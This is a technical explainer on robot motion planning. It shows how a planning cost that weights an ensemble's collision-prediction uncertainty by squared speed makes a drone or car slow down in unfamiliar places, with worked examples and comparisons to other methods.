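# Using predictive uncertainty in a robot's planning cost to make it slow down in unfamiliar situations

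## The planner, its predictions and its uncertainty

Uncertainty-aware planning is a way of controlling a robot that takes the uncertainty of its predictions into account when choosing its next movement. A learned model, usually a neural network, predicts how risky each possible movement is, and the robot also estimates how unreliable that prediction may be. Where the prediction looks unreliable, the planner treats the movement as riskier than the model's best guess. The planner also penalizes fast collisions more than slow ones, so it then chooses a slow movement. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) set out the method for robots that steer by camera in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* and tested it on a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) and a model car.

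In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, a robot learns the outcome of an action only by taking it. To learn what the moments before a collision look like, it has to collide, and a collision at speed may break it. Waiting for accidents in ordinary use does not help much either. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) points out that catastrophic navigation failures are too rare to supply the data for predicting them directly from sensor readings. To address this problem, Kahn and colleagues proposed that the robot should have its collisions early and at low speed. It moves slowly while its model is poor, collides without harm, trains on those collisions, and speeds up as the model improves.

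Another option is to accept the crashes. In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) flew a cheap drone into objects 11,500 times during about 40 hours of flight in 20 indoor environments. This was practical because the drone had a protective hull that was cheap to replace, but crashing is not an option for a heavy vehicle or one that moves among people. Researchers are still assembling crash data, such as *FPV-CRASH* (2026), a dataset for locating the moment of a crash in video from a drone's own camera.

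### How a receding-horizon planner works

A receding-horizon planner, also known as model predictive control (MPC), plans a short way ahead, executes only the start of the plan, and then plans again. On the real quadrotor of Kahn and colleagues, the planner considered the same 190 candidate action sequences in each cycle, all straight lines at constant velocity that differed in angle and speed. Each sequence covered three half-second steps, so the planner looked 1.5 seconds ahead. It computed a planning cost for every candidate, a single number in which lower is better. It then executed only the first action of the candidate with the lowest cost, took a new camera image, and scored all the candidates again.

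In symbols, the planner looks for the actions u that solve

$$\min_{u_t,\dots,u_{t+H}} \sum_{h=0}^{H} \Big[ C_{\text{TASK}}(x_{t+h},u_{t+h}) + \mathbb{1}_{\text{COLL}}\, C_{\text{COLL}}(x_{t+h}) \Big]$$

where x is the state of the robot (its position and velocity, for instance) and H is the number of steps in the horizon. The task term penalises departures from the goal, which for the quadrotor was to fly forward at 1.6 metres per second. The symbol 𝟙 equals one if the robot collides and zero if it does not, and it switches on a collision cost that Kahn and colleagues made grow with speed. They assumed that the robot's own mechanics are at least roughly known in advance, so that the planner can work out where a command will take it. What it lacks is a map. With a complete map it could check each candidate for collisions exactly. In a strange building it has to put an estimated probability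 in place of the one or the zero.

Because the planner's horizon is short, a plan may be free of collisions for its whole length and still leave the robot moving too fast to avoid a wall just beyond it. Richter, Vega-Brown and Roy (2015), in *Bayesian Learning for Safe High-Speed Navigation in Unknown Environments*, describe the conventional remedy, which is to assume that any unseen ground may hold an obstacle and to make sure the robot can always stop within the space it has already seen. In their example, this rule forces a car approaching a blind corner to slow from 4 metres per second to 1. Most corridors continue around their corners, however, and a planner with a learned estimate of the risk chose to take the same corner at 6 metres per second. A good prediction can therefore let the robot move much faster, which is the reason to use a learned model here.

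### The collision predictor

The collision probability comes from a model that takes a camera image and a sequence of planned actions and predicts how likely the quadrotor is to collide at some point within the horizon. For each image, the planner runs the model on all 190 candidate action sequences.

Kahn and colleagues used a tiny network. It passed a greyscale image of 16 by 16 pixels and the planned velocities through two layers of 40 units each and produced a logit, an unbounded score y. The logistic function L(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)) turns the logit into a probability, so a logit of 0 gives 50%, a logit of −3 about 5%, and a logit of 3 about 95%. For training data, they cut the robot's recorded journeys into stretches as long as the horizon and labelled each stretch by whether it contained a collision. Switches on the front of the car registered its collisions. A human pilot took over the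 quadrotor whenever a crash was imminent, and each takeover counted as a collision.

The network needs the planned actions as inputs so that the planner can compare the predicted costs of different speeds and slow down when that is the better choice. The network of Gandhi and colleagues receives only an image and outputs the probability that flying straight ahead is a good idea. To steer, the drone also feeds it the left and right parts of the image and turns towards the more promising side. In a narrow hallway, the drone flew 115 metres on average before a collision, compared with 96 for people who flew it from the camera picture. In a corridor with glass doors, it managed 28 metres, compared with their 84 (each figure is the average of only five runs). But because the planned speed is not an input, the network cannot be used to compare a slow pass through a doorway with a fast one.

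### Kinds of uncertainty

A probability of collision measures uncertainty about whether a collision will happen, which is easy to confuse with uncertainty about the probability itself. A robot vacuum cleaner with a collision predictor can illustrate the difference.

The **predictive standard deviation**, written σ, is the spread of a model's predictions for one input. To have a spread at all, one needs several predictions, which come either from an ensemble (several models trained separately for the same task) or from random variations of one network. Suppose that five predictors evaluate the same image of a chair leg and the same planned path, and all return something close to 5%. Then σ is small. For a glass coffee table they return 2%, 10%, 45%, 70% and 90%. The average is 43%, but the average conceals how little the five models agree, and σ is large. (Kahn and colleagues took the spread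 of the logits and not of the probabilities.)

**Epistemic uncertainty** comes from a lack of data, and more data would reduce it. The vacuum cleaner has hardly ever been under the new sofa, so its predictor may be badly wrong about the clearance there. A few more trips would provide the missing data.

**Aleatoric uncertainty** is randomness in the world or in the sensors that more data would not reduce. Suppose a cat lying in the hall moves out of the way one time in three. After a thousand encounters, the predictor may have learned that proportion exactly, but nobody can tell whether the cat will move today. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (2023) gives the example of an input that holds too little information for a correct answer, a problem that more training examples do not solve.

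An **unfamiliar input**, or out-of-distribution input, is one unlike those in the training data. A garden shed full of flowerpots would be unfamiliar to the vacuum cleaner, which was trained in a flat. Epistemic uncertainty about such a scene is high whatever the model outputs, and the method is used in the hope that σ will be high too.

Only epistemic uncertainty gives the robot a reason to move slowly now and faster later, because the slow trips produce the data that remove it. A single network trained to output both a prediction and a variance, without an ensemble, is therefore not enough. Kahn and colleagues object that such a network learns its variance from the training examples alone, so the variance measures the noise in those examples. It is not guaranteed to be large in an unfamiliar place such as the garden shed.

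### Why a network can be confident about something new

Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs match the labels on the recorded examples, but it does not constrain the output for an image far from all of them. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a very common family of networks gives confident predictions far from the training data, rather than predictions near 50%.

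A ReLU unit passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from such units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and inside each region its output is an affine function, that is, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Now take some input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The regions are finite in number and convex (a straight line that leaves one never comes back to it), so the growing input must eventually enter a region and stay there for good. From then on the logit of a yes-or-no predictor is

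$$y(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(w \cdot x) + b$$

with fixed weights w and constant b. Unless w · x happens to be exactly zero, the logit grows without limit in one direction or the other, and the logistic function pushes the probability towards 0 or 1. For a collision predictor, a mistaken 1 costs some time. A mistaken 0 is near-certainty that the way is clear, in a place the robot has never seen. The hidden layers of Kahn and colleagues' own predictor consist of ReLU units.

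The theorem does not directly cover camera images, because pixels have a maximum brightness and so an image cannot be scaled up forever. However, the same paper also reports experiments on images. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 95% on new photographs of those ten kinds. On photographs of house numbers, its average confidence was still 80%, whereas equal confidence in each of the ten kinds would give 10%. The effect varies, and a network trained on handwritten digits averaged 49% on greyscale versions of the animal and vehicle photographs. A network that processes a robot's camera images is therefore likely to be highly confident in many unfamiliar places, though not all.

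Hein and colleagues argue that rescaling the final scores cannot fix this, because the problem lies in how the network extends its function beyond the data. Another type of network, whose units respond only near stored training examples, does assign equal probability to every class far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class to the classifier whose score overwhelms the others as the input moves away from the data. Hein and colleagues also tried training the network to be unsure about images of noise. Average confidence on the house numbers fell from 80% to 26%, but on CIFAR-100, photographs of other everyday objects, it stayed at 76%. The CIFAR-100 result is worrying for robotics because a strange room resembles a familiar room much more than it resembles noise.

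### Earlier approaches to caution

Many earlier systems dealt with untrustworthy predictions by using a separate monitor to detect trouble and switch to a fail-safe controller. *Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) describes one such system for a drone that flew through dense forest at 1.5 metres per second. Its monitor was a network that scored each stretch of video from 0 to 1 for how likely the drone's vision system was to fail on it. When the score rose above 0.5, the drone abandoned its plan and flew hand-designed sideways and vertical movements, three seconds at a time, until the score fell enough for normal planning to resume. The drone averaged over 1,000 metres without a pilot stepping in. The cost function of Kahn and colleagues is meant to replace the monitor, switch and fail-safe controller with one extra term that slows the robot gradually, without a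 threshold.

They criticized the older design partly because the monitor is itself an ordinary trained network, and may mark an unfamiliar scene as safe for the reasons just given. Daftry and colleagues report that their monitor did flag open ground, which it had not seen in training, but they had no ground truth during those flights and offer the result as an illustration.

The idea of using a model's uncertainty to restrain a controller is much older than either system. Schneider (1996), in *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, took it from dual control, a theory of how to steer a system while still learning about it. Dual control divides a decision into a deterministic component, which acts as if the model were correct, a cautionary component, which allows for the model's errors, and a probing component, which takes some risk to obtain better data.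 Much of reinforcement learning had encouraged probing, but Schneider wanted caution for industrial machinery that must not fail while it learns. He recognized that this requires a model that "predicts its own ignorance" where data are missing.

His test used a simulated cart that had to travel quickly to a target while balancing a pole. When the cart started at the full distance from the target, a planner that treated its learned model as correct dropped the pole. The cautious planner, with the same 50 data points, kept the pole within 0.13 radians (about 7 degrees) of upright on its first run, at a cost of 12,393. With the data from its own runs added, the cost fell to 7,114 and then to 6,270, and the pole never dropped. Kahn and colleagues later wanted a drone to behave the same way, cautiously at first and less so with experience.

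Richter, Ware and Roy (2014) applied the idea to fast vehicles in *High-speed autonomous navigation of unknown environments using learned probabilities of collision*, in which a model car with a laser range-finder reached 4 metres per second indoors. The 2015 version added a fallback for unfamiliar places. It estimates the probability of collision as a weighted average over similar past situations, combined with a prior, a built-in assumption that carries the weight of five data points. The prior encodes the conventional rule that a speed is safe if the car can stop within the free space in view. It hardly matters when there are hundreds of similar situations, but it determines the estimate when there are none.

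Richter and colleagues tested the fallback in simulation, using training data from hallways and test courses that ran from a hallway into a forest. The car finished all 25 courses with the prior and 12% of them without it. Overconfidence did not cause the failures. With no forest data and almost no prior, the model gave every action in the forest a 50% probability of collision. Because the collision penalty did not depend on speed, it added the same amount to the cost of every action. The planner therefore chose by travel time alone, and the car accelerated to full speed. Uncertainty slows a robot down only if it adds more to the planning cost at high speed than at low speed.

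The 2015 planner needed people to write the stopping rule and to reduce each situation to four hand-chosen quantities, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. Kahn and colleagues removed both requirements. Their network works from raw images, an ensemble with random variations supplies σ, and a collision cost that grows with speed replaces the stopping rule. The drawback is that the planner now depends on an accurate σ. The robot may crash at speed if σ is too small in an unfamiliar place. Kahn and colleagues warn that if σ is too large everywhere, the robot will be "perpetually scared" and never perform its task well.

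## Writing a cost that lowers speed when uncertainty rises

Kahn and colleagues wanted the planner to choose slow plans over fast ones in unfamiliar places, so they multiplied the square of the robot's speed by a pessimistic probability of collision, which grows with the model's uncertainty.

### The cost, term by term

The total cost of a candidate plan is

$$C = C_{\text{TASK}} + \tilde P\,\lambda_{\text{COLL}}\,v^2, \qquad \tilde P = L\big(\mathbb{E}[f] + \lambda_{\text{STD}}\,\mathrm{sd}[f]\big)$$

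where v is the planned speed and f is the logit that the collision predictor computes for this plan. E[f] is the average of the logits from all the models in the ensemble, sd[f] is their standard deviation σ, and L is the logistic function.

The user chooses the uncertainty weight λ_STD, which can be zero or higher. At zero, P̃ is the ordinary predicted probability of collision. At 2, the planner adds two standard deviations to the average logit before converting it to a probability. If the logits are normally distributed, this is equivalent to using a high quantile. The planner adds σ to the logit rather than to the probability because probabilities near 0 or 1 would hide most of the disagreement between predictions.

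P̃ always lies between 0 and 1. It is a deliberately pessimistic estimate of collision probability, used only to rank plans, so a P̃ of 0.88 in an unfamiliar room does not mean that the robot would collide there 88 times in 100.

The collision weight λ_COLL sets the size of the collision cost relative to the task cost. Suppose the weight is 5, the robot should fly at 1.6 metres per second, and the task cost is the squared difference from that speed. Standing still then has a task cost of 1.6² = 2.56. A collision that is certain to happen at 0.72 metres per second adds about the same amount, because 5 × 0.72² ≈ 2.59.

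The last factor is the squared speed. Kinetic energy also grows with the square of speed, so a collision at twice the speed has four times the energy and four times the cost. The square is one simple choice among costs that grow with speed.

Training the predictor can also take the consequences of a failure into account. Ferzana (2026), in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, starts from the same observation, that a near-miss at low speed is not equivalent to one at high speed, and weights the predictor's errors by their consequences. In a simulated test where 108 of 600 runs ended in contact, a fixed weighting raised the share of collisions that the predictor caught from 85% to 97%, with a false-positive rate of 41%. A weighting that adapts to the situation raised the share to 98%, with a false-positive rate of 80%. A planner that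 multiplied such a predictor's output by squared speed would count the consequences twice. In Kahn and colleagues' cost, the predictor estimates only whether a collision will happen, and the planner adds the consequences afterwards, so a user can change λ_COLL without retraining the network.

Kahn and colleagues also simplified the formula by using one collision probability for the whole planning horizon and the speed at its end. Strictly, the planner should multiply the probability of a collision at each time step by the speed at that step, but they found that the simplification worked equally well. For the quadrotor, the speed factor is the same either way because every candidate plan keeps a constant velocity.

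### Four combinations of danger and uncertainty

The predictor may or may not predict a collision, and its models may agree or disagree. For each combination, the table gives P̃ and the speed that minimises the planning cost, using the squared task cost above. The target speed and λ_STD = 2 match the experiments with the real quadrotor. The collision weight of 5, all the logits, and any worked numbers below without a named source are invented for illustration.

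| Situation | Average logit | σ | P̃ | Best speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts no collision, models agree | −4 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.29 |
| Predicts no collision, models disagree | −4 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Predicts a collision, models agree | 2 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Predicts a collision, models disagree | 2 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.27 |

The robot moves fast only when the predicted collision probability is low and the models' predictions agree. σ is never negative, so it can only raise P̃. Uncertainty about a predicted collision therefore never makes the robot go faster, even though the way may be clear.

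The planner also reacts in almost the same way to a wall it recognises and to a corridor it has never seen, because at a given speed it treats an 88% that comes from a clear view of an obstacle the same as an 88% that comes from disagreement. This is enough for choosing a speed, but an engineer who wants to know why the robot is moving slowly has to look at E[f] and σ separately. *Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots* (2026) points out that unfamiliar ground and ground that is hard to cross are related but distinct. Its map for a four-legged robot therefore stores predicted terrain properties and epistemic uncertainty in separate layers and combines them into one score only at the end, so the user can adjust the penalty on uncertainty without changing the predictor.

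### How far the robot slows down

The best speed follows from a short calculation. Let v* be the target speed, let the task cost be (v − v*)², and for now hold P̃ fixed for all speeds. The planner then minimises

$$C(v) = (v - v^*)^2 + \lambda_{\text{COLL}}\tilde P\,v^2$$

At the minimum the slope is zero, so 2(v − v*) + 2λ_COLL P̃ v = 0, which gives

$$v_{\text{best}} = \frac{v^*}{1 + \lambda_{\text{COLL}}\tilde P}$$

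In a familiar corridor with an average logit of −4 and σ = 0.5, the adjusted logit is −4 + 2 × 0.5 = −3. P̃ is then about 0.05 and the best speed is 1.6/1.24, or 1.29 metres per second. In an unfamiliar room where the average logit is still −4 but σ = 3, the adjusted logit is +2, P̃ is about 0.88 and the best speed is 0.30 metres per second. A planner that ignored uncertainty would use a logit of −4 and fly at 1.47 metres per second in both places.

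Ignoring σ and raising the collision weight instead would slow the robot in the familiar corridor as much as in the strange room, because the two places have the same average logit. With the unadjusted probability of 1.8%, λ_COLL would have to be about 245 to bring the speed in both places down to 0.30 metres per second.

The squared task cost is an assumption, because Kahn and colleagues write only that they encoded the task as an ℓ² norm, the ordinary length of a vector. Read literally, that would make the cost the absolute speed error, |v − v*|, but squared errors are common in this kind of planner. For example, *Agile Mobility with Rapid Online Adaptation via Meta-learning and Uncertainty-aware MPPI* (2024) uses the squared distance between the robot's state and a reference.

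With the absolute difference, the planner minimises |v − v*| + λ_COLL P̃ v². Below the target speed, each extra metre per second lowers the task cost by exactly 1 and raises the collision cost by 2λ_COLL P̃ v. The two balance at v = 1/(2λ_COLL P̃). If that speed lies above the target, the robot simply flies at the target, so

$$v_{\text{best}} = \min\left(v^*,\ \frac{1}{2\lambda_{\text{COLL}}\tilde P}\right)$$

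The next table compares the two versions for an average logit of −4.

| σ | P̃ | Best speed, squared task cost (m/s) | Best speed, absolute task cost (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 1.47 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.29 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

With the squared cost, the robot moves somewhat below its target speed even where it is confident and safe, because small departures from the target are barely penalized. With the absolute cost, it keeps its full speed until P̃ reaches 1/(2λ_COLL v*), here 6.25%, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.65. Beyond this point, the speed falls quickly. The absolute cost therefore brings back something like a threshold, although nobody set it by hand and the speed still changes continuously.

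The two versions also respond differently to a change in target speed. Under the squared cost, the robot flies at the same fraction of its target speed for a given level of risk, whatever the target is. Under the absolute cost, a robot with a lower target speed tolerates more risk before it slows down. With the target of 0.5 metres per second that Kahn and colleagues set for their simulated quadrotor, and the same weight of 5, the threshold rises from 6.25% to 20%. A value of λ_COLL chosen for one version will therefore produce different behaviour in the other.

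Neither version brings the robot to a halt. P̃ cannot exceed 1, so the lowest-cost speed never falls below v*/(1 + λ_COLL), or 0.27 metres per second, with the squared cost, or below 0.10 metres per second with the absolute cost. The collision term and its slope are both zero at a standstill, so moving slightly always lowers the total cost. This suits a robot that is supposed to learn from gentle collisions, but not a machine for which any contact is unacceptable. The planner can also only choose from its list of candidate plans, so if the slowest one moves at 0.5 metres per second, the robot will not go slower than that.

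### Slower plans also cover less ground

So far P̃ has been the same at every speed, but it can differ between a slow plan and a fast one because the predictor takes the planned actions as an input. Over its 1.5-second horizon, the quadrotor covers 2.4 metres at 1.6 metres per second but only 0.45 metres at 0.3 metres per second. Only the fast plan would reach a pillar 1.5 metres ahead within that horizon.

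If P̃ rises smoothly with speed, the calculation gains a term for its slope P̃′:

$$v_{\text{best}} = \frac{v^*}{1 + \lambda_{\text{COLL}}\left(\tilde P + \tfrac{1}{2}\,v_{\text{best}}\,\tilde P'\right)}$$

v_best now appears on both sides because P̃ and P̃′ must be evaluated at that speed. When P̃′ is positive, the robot flies slower than the speed the simpler formula gives for the same P̃.

Near a recognised obstacle, the effect is more like a step. Suppose the models' predictions agree about the pillar, and P̃ is 0.02 for plans too slow to reach it and 0.95 for the rest. At a distance of 1.5 metres, the dividing speed is 1 metre per second. A plan just below that speed costs about 0.46 under the squared task cost, and one just above it costs about 5.1, so the robot slows to 1 metre per second. At 0.75 metres the limit is 0.5 metres per second, and the robot continues to slow in proportion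 to the remaining distance. If it cannot steer around the pillar, then at about 22 centimetres slowing further costs more than bumping into the pillar at 0.28 metres per second, so the planner selects the plan that hits it.

Richter and colleagues achieved this kind of slowing without a speed factor in the cost. Their planner chooses the action that minimises travel time plus J_c · f_c, where f_c is the predicted probability of collision and J_c is a fixed penalty, the same for a collision at any speed. Every action in their library is 2 metres long, so slower actions take more time rather than covering less ground. The car slows down because f_c depends on speed. For training, they labelled an action as a collision if a search from its end state could find no safe way to continue for the next three actions, or 6 metres. A car that approaches a hairpin bend at 8 metres per second is in such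 a state, while a slower car might still make the turn.

A fixed penalty can work well where the predictor has plenty of data. In Richter and colleagues' 1,600 simulated runs through 25 hallway maps, the car crashed every time when the penalty, J_c, was very low and never when it was above 0.25. At 0.25, the car drove about 80% faster than a planner that always kept enough visible free space to stop.

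In an unfamiliar place, however, the predictor may not have learned how risk depends on speed, as when Richter and colleagues' car accelerated in the forest. Kahn and colleagues' cost includes the squared speed, which does not have to be learned, so it still favours slow plans when the predictor's output is the same for every plan.

This cost does not guarantee that the robot will slow down, though, because the network can be wrong in different ways about different plans. In the strange room, the slow plan at 0.30 metres per second with P̃ = 0.88 costs about 2.09. The plan at the full 1.6 metres per second costs 12.8 times its own P̃. If the network predicted with little uncertainty that the fast plan was safe, giving it a P̃ below about 0.16, that plan would cost less and the robot would fly through the strange room at full speed.

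### What happens without the speed factor

Many planners add uncertainty to the cost without multiplying it by speed. They use a cost of the form

$$C = C_{\text{TASK}} + \mu + \lambda\sigma$$

where μ is the predicted risk or difficulty and λ is a weight. *ProTrav* (2026), a method for driving over rough terrain, uses the average traversability cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. *Agile Mobility* adds a multiple of the uncertainty to its squared tracking error, in order to discourage actions about which the model is not confident. *Continual Learning for Traversability Prediction with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation* (2026) adds the variance σ² to a cost for wheel slip and a cost for progress towards the goal.

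These costs do not by themselves make a robot slow down in an unfamiliar place. Suppose three plans cost 1, 2 and 4 without the uncertainty term, and σ is the same for all three because the whole room is unfamiliar. With λσ = 6, they cost 7, 8 and 10. The first plan still has the lowest cost, and would for any λ, because adding the same constant to every plan's cost does not change their ranking.

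Adding a constant to every plan's cost also has no effect on planners that blend plans instead of picking one. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which *ProTrav* uses, samples many control sequences and averages them, giving exponentially more weight to those with lower costs. The constant scales all the weights by the same factor, which cancels when the planner normalises them.

Kahn and colleagues' cost function avoids this problem because it multiplies the constant by a quantity that depends on each plan's speed. With P̃ = 0.88 for every candidate plan, the collision term is about 11.3 at 1.6 metres per second and only 0.4 at 0.3 metres per second.

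An additive cost can even favour speed. Some planners add a penalty at every time step based on the uncertainty at the robot's position. If an unfamiliar patch of ground is 3 metres long and a step lasts half a second, a robot crossing at 1.5 metres per second incurs the penalty four times, and one crossing at 0.5 metres per second incurs it twelve times. If the planning horizon extends past the patch, the planner will choose the faster crossing. Multiplying the penalty by speed would make the total the same at any speed, because time multiplied by speed is distance. Multiplying it by the square of speed would give the slower crossing the lower total.

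An additive cost does lower the speed, however, if σ is larger for fast plans than for slow ones, because λσ then penalises fast plans more. This is probably the case for a model trained mostly on slow driving. But a model trained mainly on fast driving might be more certain about fast plans, and the same cost would then make the robot speed up.

### Slowing down and going around

An additive cost reliably produces detours. If σ is high in one direction and low in another, the planner favors the direction with low σ.

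Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, chose this behaviour on purpose. They took the ensemble method of Kahn and colleagues and applied it to a simulated robot that had to avoid moving obstacles such as pedestrians. For each of 11 candidate movements, which differed in heading, their planner computes

$$C = \lambda_v \mathrm{Var}(P_{\text{coll}}) + \lambda_c \mathbb{E}[P_{\text{coll}}] + \lambda_g t_{\text{goal}}$$

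where P_coll is the collision probability and t_goal is the estimated time to the goal. The weights at the end of training were λ_v = 200, λ_c = 25 and λ_g = 2. They left the speed factor out because slowing down or stopping is not always safe, for example on a highway or when another road user is hostile.

An example with these weights and some invented predictions shows the difference between the two behaviours. The average collision probability is 0.1 for every heading. Straight ahead, where an unfamiliar pedestrian is walking, the variance is 0.05 and the goal is 5 seconds away. To the left, the variance is 0.005 and the goal is 6 seconds away. The variance, collision and time terms add up to 10 + 2.5 + 10 = 22.5 for going straight and 1 + 2.5 + 12 = 15.5 for going left, so the robot goes around the pedestrian. If the variance were also 0.05 to the left, going left would cost 24.5 and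 the robot would go straight, as it would with no uncertainty estimate.

In the simulations of Lütjens and colleagues, predictions were usually more uncertain for movements towards the obstacle than for movements into free space, a difference the robot needs to choose a detour. When they added noise to the obstacle's position and velocity, or hid one of the two, their robot collided less often than one that ignored uncertainty. When they randomly dropped some of the observations, the two robots collided about equally often.

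Penalizing uncertainty can steer a robot into places that are predictable but unsafe. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) tested a planner whose cost was the distance to the goal plus λσ, where σ measured how much the models disagreed about the robot's next state, plus a very small penalty for large actions. In a simulated arena with fixed and moving obstacles, the collision rate rose from 26% without the uncertainty term to 34% with λ = 5. Wang attributes this to the term pushing the robot towards places where its motion was easy to predict, which in narrow corridors were often close to obstacles. The result is evidence against using σ to choose a route. We can infer much less from it about using σ to choose a speed, because the cost had no speed factor and the experiment counted gentle and violent collisions equally.

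The planner of Kahn and colleagues can do both, since its candidates differ in direction as well as speed. To see which it prefers, treat the quadrotor's task as a target velocity of 1.6 metres per second straight ahead, and use the squared distance from it as the task cost. For a plan at an angle θ from straight ahead, the best speed and the resulting cost are

$$v_{\text{best}} = \frac{v^*\cos\theta}{1 + \lambda_{\text{COLL}}\tilde P_\theta}, \qquad C_{\text{best}} = v^{*2}\left(1 - \frac{\cos^2\theta}{1 + \lambda_{\text{COLL}}\tilde P_\theta}\right)$$

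where P̃_θ is the pessimistic collision probability in that direction. Suppose that the way ahead is strange, with P̃ = 0.88, and that a familiar opening with P̃ = 0.05 lies 45 degrees to the side. Creeping straight ahead at 0.30 metres per second costs 2.09. Turning towards the opening and flying at 0.91 metres per second costs 1.53, so the robot turns. In fact, it would turn by as much as 61 degrees to avoid the strange area. It slows down only if everything within that range looks about equally uncertain, as it does when the robot enters a new building.

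The model car turns even more readily. Its task was to drive at 1.2 metres per second in any direction, so steering carries no penalty, and at any speed the planner takes whichever of its 49 curved paths has the lowest P̃. A robot with such a task might keep avoiding unfamiliar areas and never collect the data that would make them familiar. A user who wants it to explore those areas slowly has to give it a task that leads there.

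The objection of Lütjens and colleagues still holds on a highway. A truck that brakes hard in dense traffic because its model's uncertainty is high may cause the accident it is trying to avoid. Squared speed is also a poor measure of harm when the other vehicles are moving. If a truck and the car behind it are both travelling at 25 metres per second, a collision between them may be mild, but if the truck slows to 5 and the car does not, the car will hit it at a relative speed of 20. Using the robot's speed relative to the obstacle, instead of its own speed, would measure harm better, but the planner would then need to predict how the other vehicles move.

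*Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) instead uses uncertainty to widen the safety distances around other vehicles. In simulated highway traffic, the wider distances consistently reduced or eliminated collisions for the versions of the controller that had collided without them, and also lowered those versions' total cost. For versions that already had no collisions, the wider distances sometimes only raised the cost.

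A planner can also decide separately where to drive and how fast. *TravSUITE* (2026), a system for off-road driving, predicts a map of costs and a map of speeds, each with a full distribution of possible values. It uses the average of the worst outcomes for the costs and lets the user choose a quantile for the speeds, so the user can slow the vehicle without making it take longer detours. The system can also adjust its tolerance for risky terrain while it drives, lowering it a little whenever the vehicle exceeds a set speed and raising it whenever the vehicle falls below another. This helps when caution has brought the vehicle almost to a stop, a problem that can be fixed only with more data when using the cost of Kahn and colleagues.

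Low speeds can cause their own problems if the robot's motion model is also learned. *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (2026) trained a motion model for an off-road vehicle and found that the model sometimes predicted a sideways drift at low speeds. When an obstacle blocked the way ahead, the planner could use this false drift to find a lower-cost plan. The paper added a cost on sideways slip to prevent this, designed to behave well at very low speeds. The planner also penalises acceleration, with separate settings for speeding up and slowing down, which makes it favour the brake over the throttle.

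## Estimating the predictive standard deviation

The planner depends on an accurate σ. The usual estimators compute it by running several networks, or one network several times, for every candidate plan.

### Why a network's own variance is not enough

It would be cheaper to train one network with two outputs, a prediction μ and a variance s². For a measured quantity y, such as the distance to a wall, such a network usually learns by minimising the negative log-likelihood, which apart from a constant is

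$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2s^2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln s^2$$

The first term penalises a variance that is too small for the error, and the second penalises a large variance. For a group of similar examples, the loss is lowest when s² equals their average squared error. If the network's distances to brick walls are typically wrong by 10 centimetres, it learns an s of about 10 centimetres for brick walls. If the training data contain no mirrors, the loss does not depend on what the network outputs for a mirror, so an s of 1 centimetre and an s of 10 metres give the same loss. The s it does output is a side effect of weights that training adjusted for other objects.

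A collision either happens or doesn't, so the predicted probability p determines the variance, which is p(1 − p). A prediction of 5% implies a variance of 0.0475 whether the network has trained on a thousand similar doorways or on none.

### Bootstrapped ensembles

Bootstrapping resamples a dataset to imitate what would have happened if the robot had collected slightly different data. To build an ensemble of B networks:

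1. Draw N examples at random, with replacement, from the N recorded examples. Some appear several times, and about 37% do not appear at all.
2. Give a new network random initial weights and train it on this sample.
3. Repeat both steps until there are B networks.
4. At run time, evaluate each candidate plan with all B networks and take the mean and standard deviation of their logits.

The networks agree about a doorway that appears in hundreds of examples, because every network trains on plenty of them. If only two examples show a glass table, about one network in seven trains on neither, and the predictions for the table diverge. Many builders skip the resampling and vary only the initial weights and the order of examples, which gives a "deep ensemble".

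The method requires training and storing B networks and evaluating every plan with each of them. For the quadrotor's 190 candidate plans, 50 networks would require 9,500 evaluations per planning cycle. Kahn and colleagues used 50 networks in simulation but only 5 on the real robots, because the planner had to run in real time. They warn that so few networks often give an inaccurate σ.

If the logits are normally distributed, a standard deviation computed from 50 networks lies between 0.80 and 1.20 times the true value in 95% of cases. With 5 networks, the range is 0.35 to 1.67. In the strange room from the previous section, the average logit is −4 and the true σ is 3, and the robot should fly at 0.30 metres per second. If five networks give a σ of 1.04, at the bottom of the range, P̃ is 0.13 and the robot flies at 0.97 metres per second. The planner also picks the plan with the lowest planning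 cost from many candidates, which favours plans whose σ was underestimated.

A larger ensemble does not help if its members make the same mistake. Far from the training data, no member has seen anything relevant. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) points out that disagreement then reveals an unfamiliar input only when the members happen to extrapolate differently.

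Even a growing σ may be too small to matter. Hein and colleagues proved that the logit of a ReLU network eventually follows a straight line as an input is scaled up by a factor α, and this holds for each member of an ensemble. Let m be the slope of a member's line. Far from the data, the adjusted logit then behaves like

$$\alpha\,\big(\mathbb{E}[m] + \lambda_{\text{STD}}\,\mathrm{sd}[m]\big)$$

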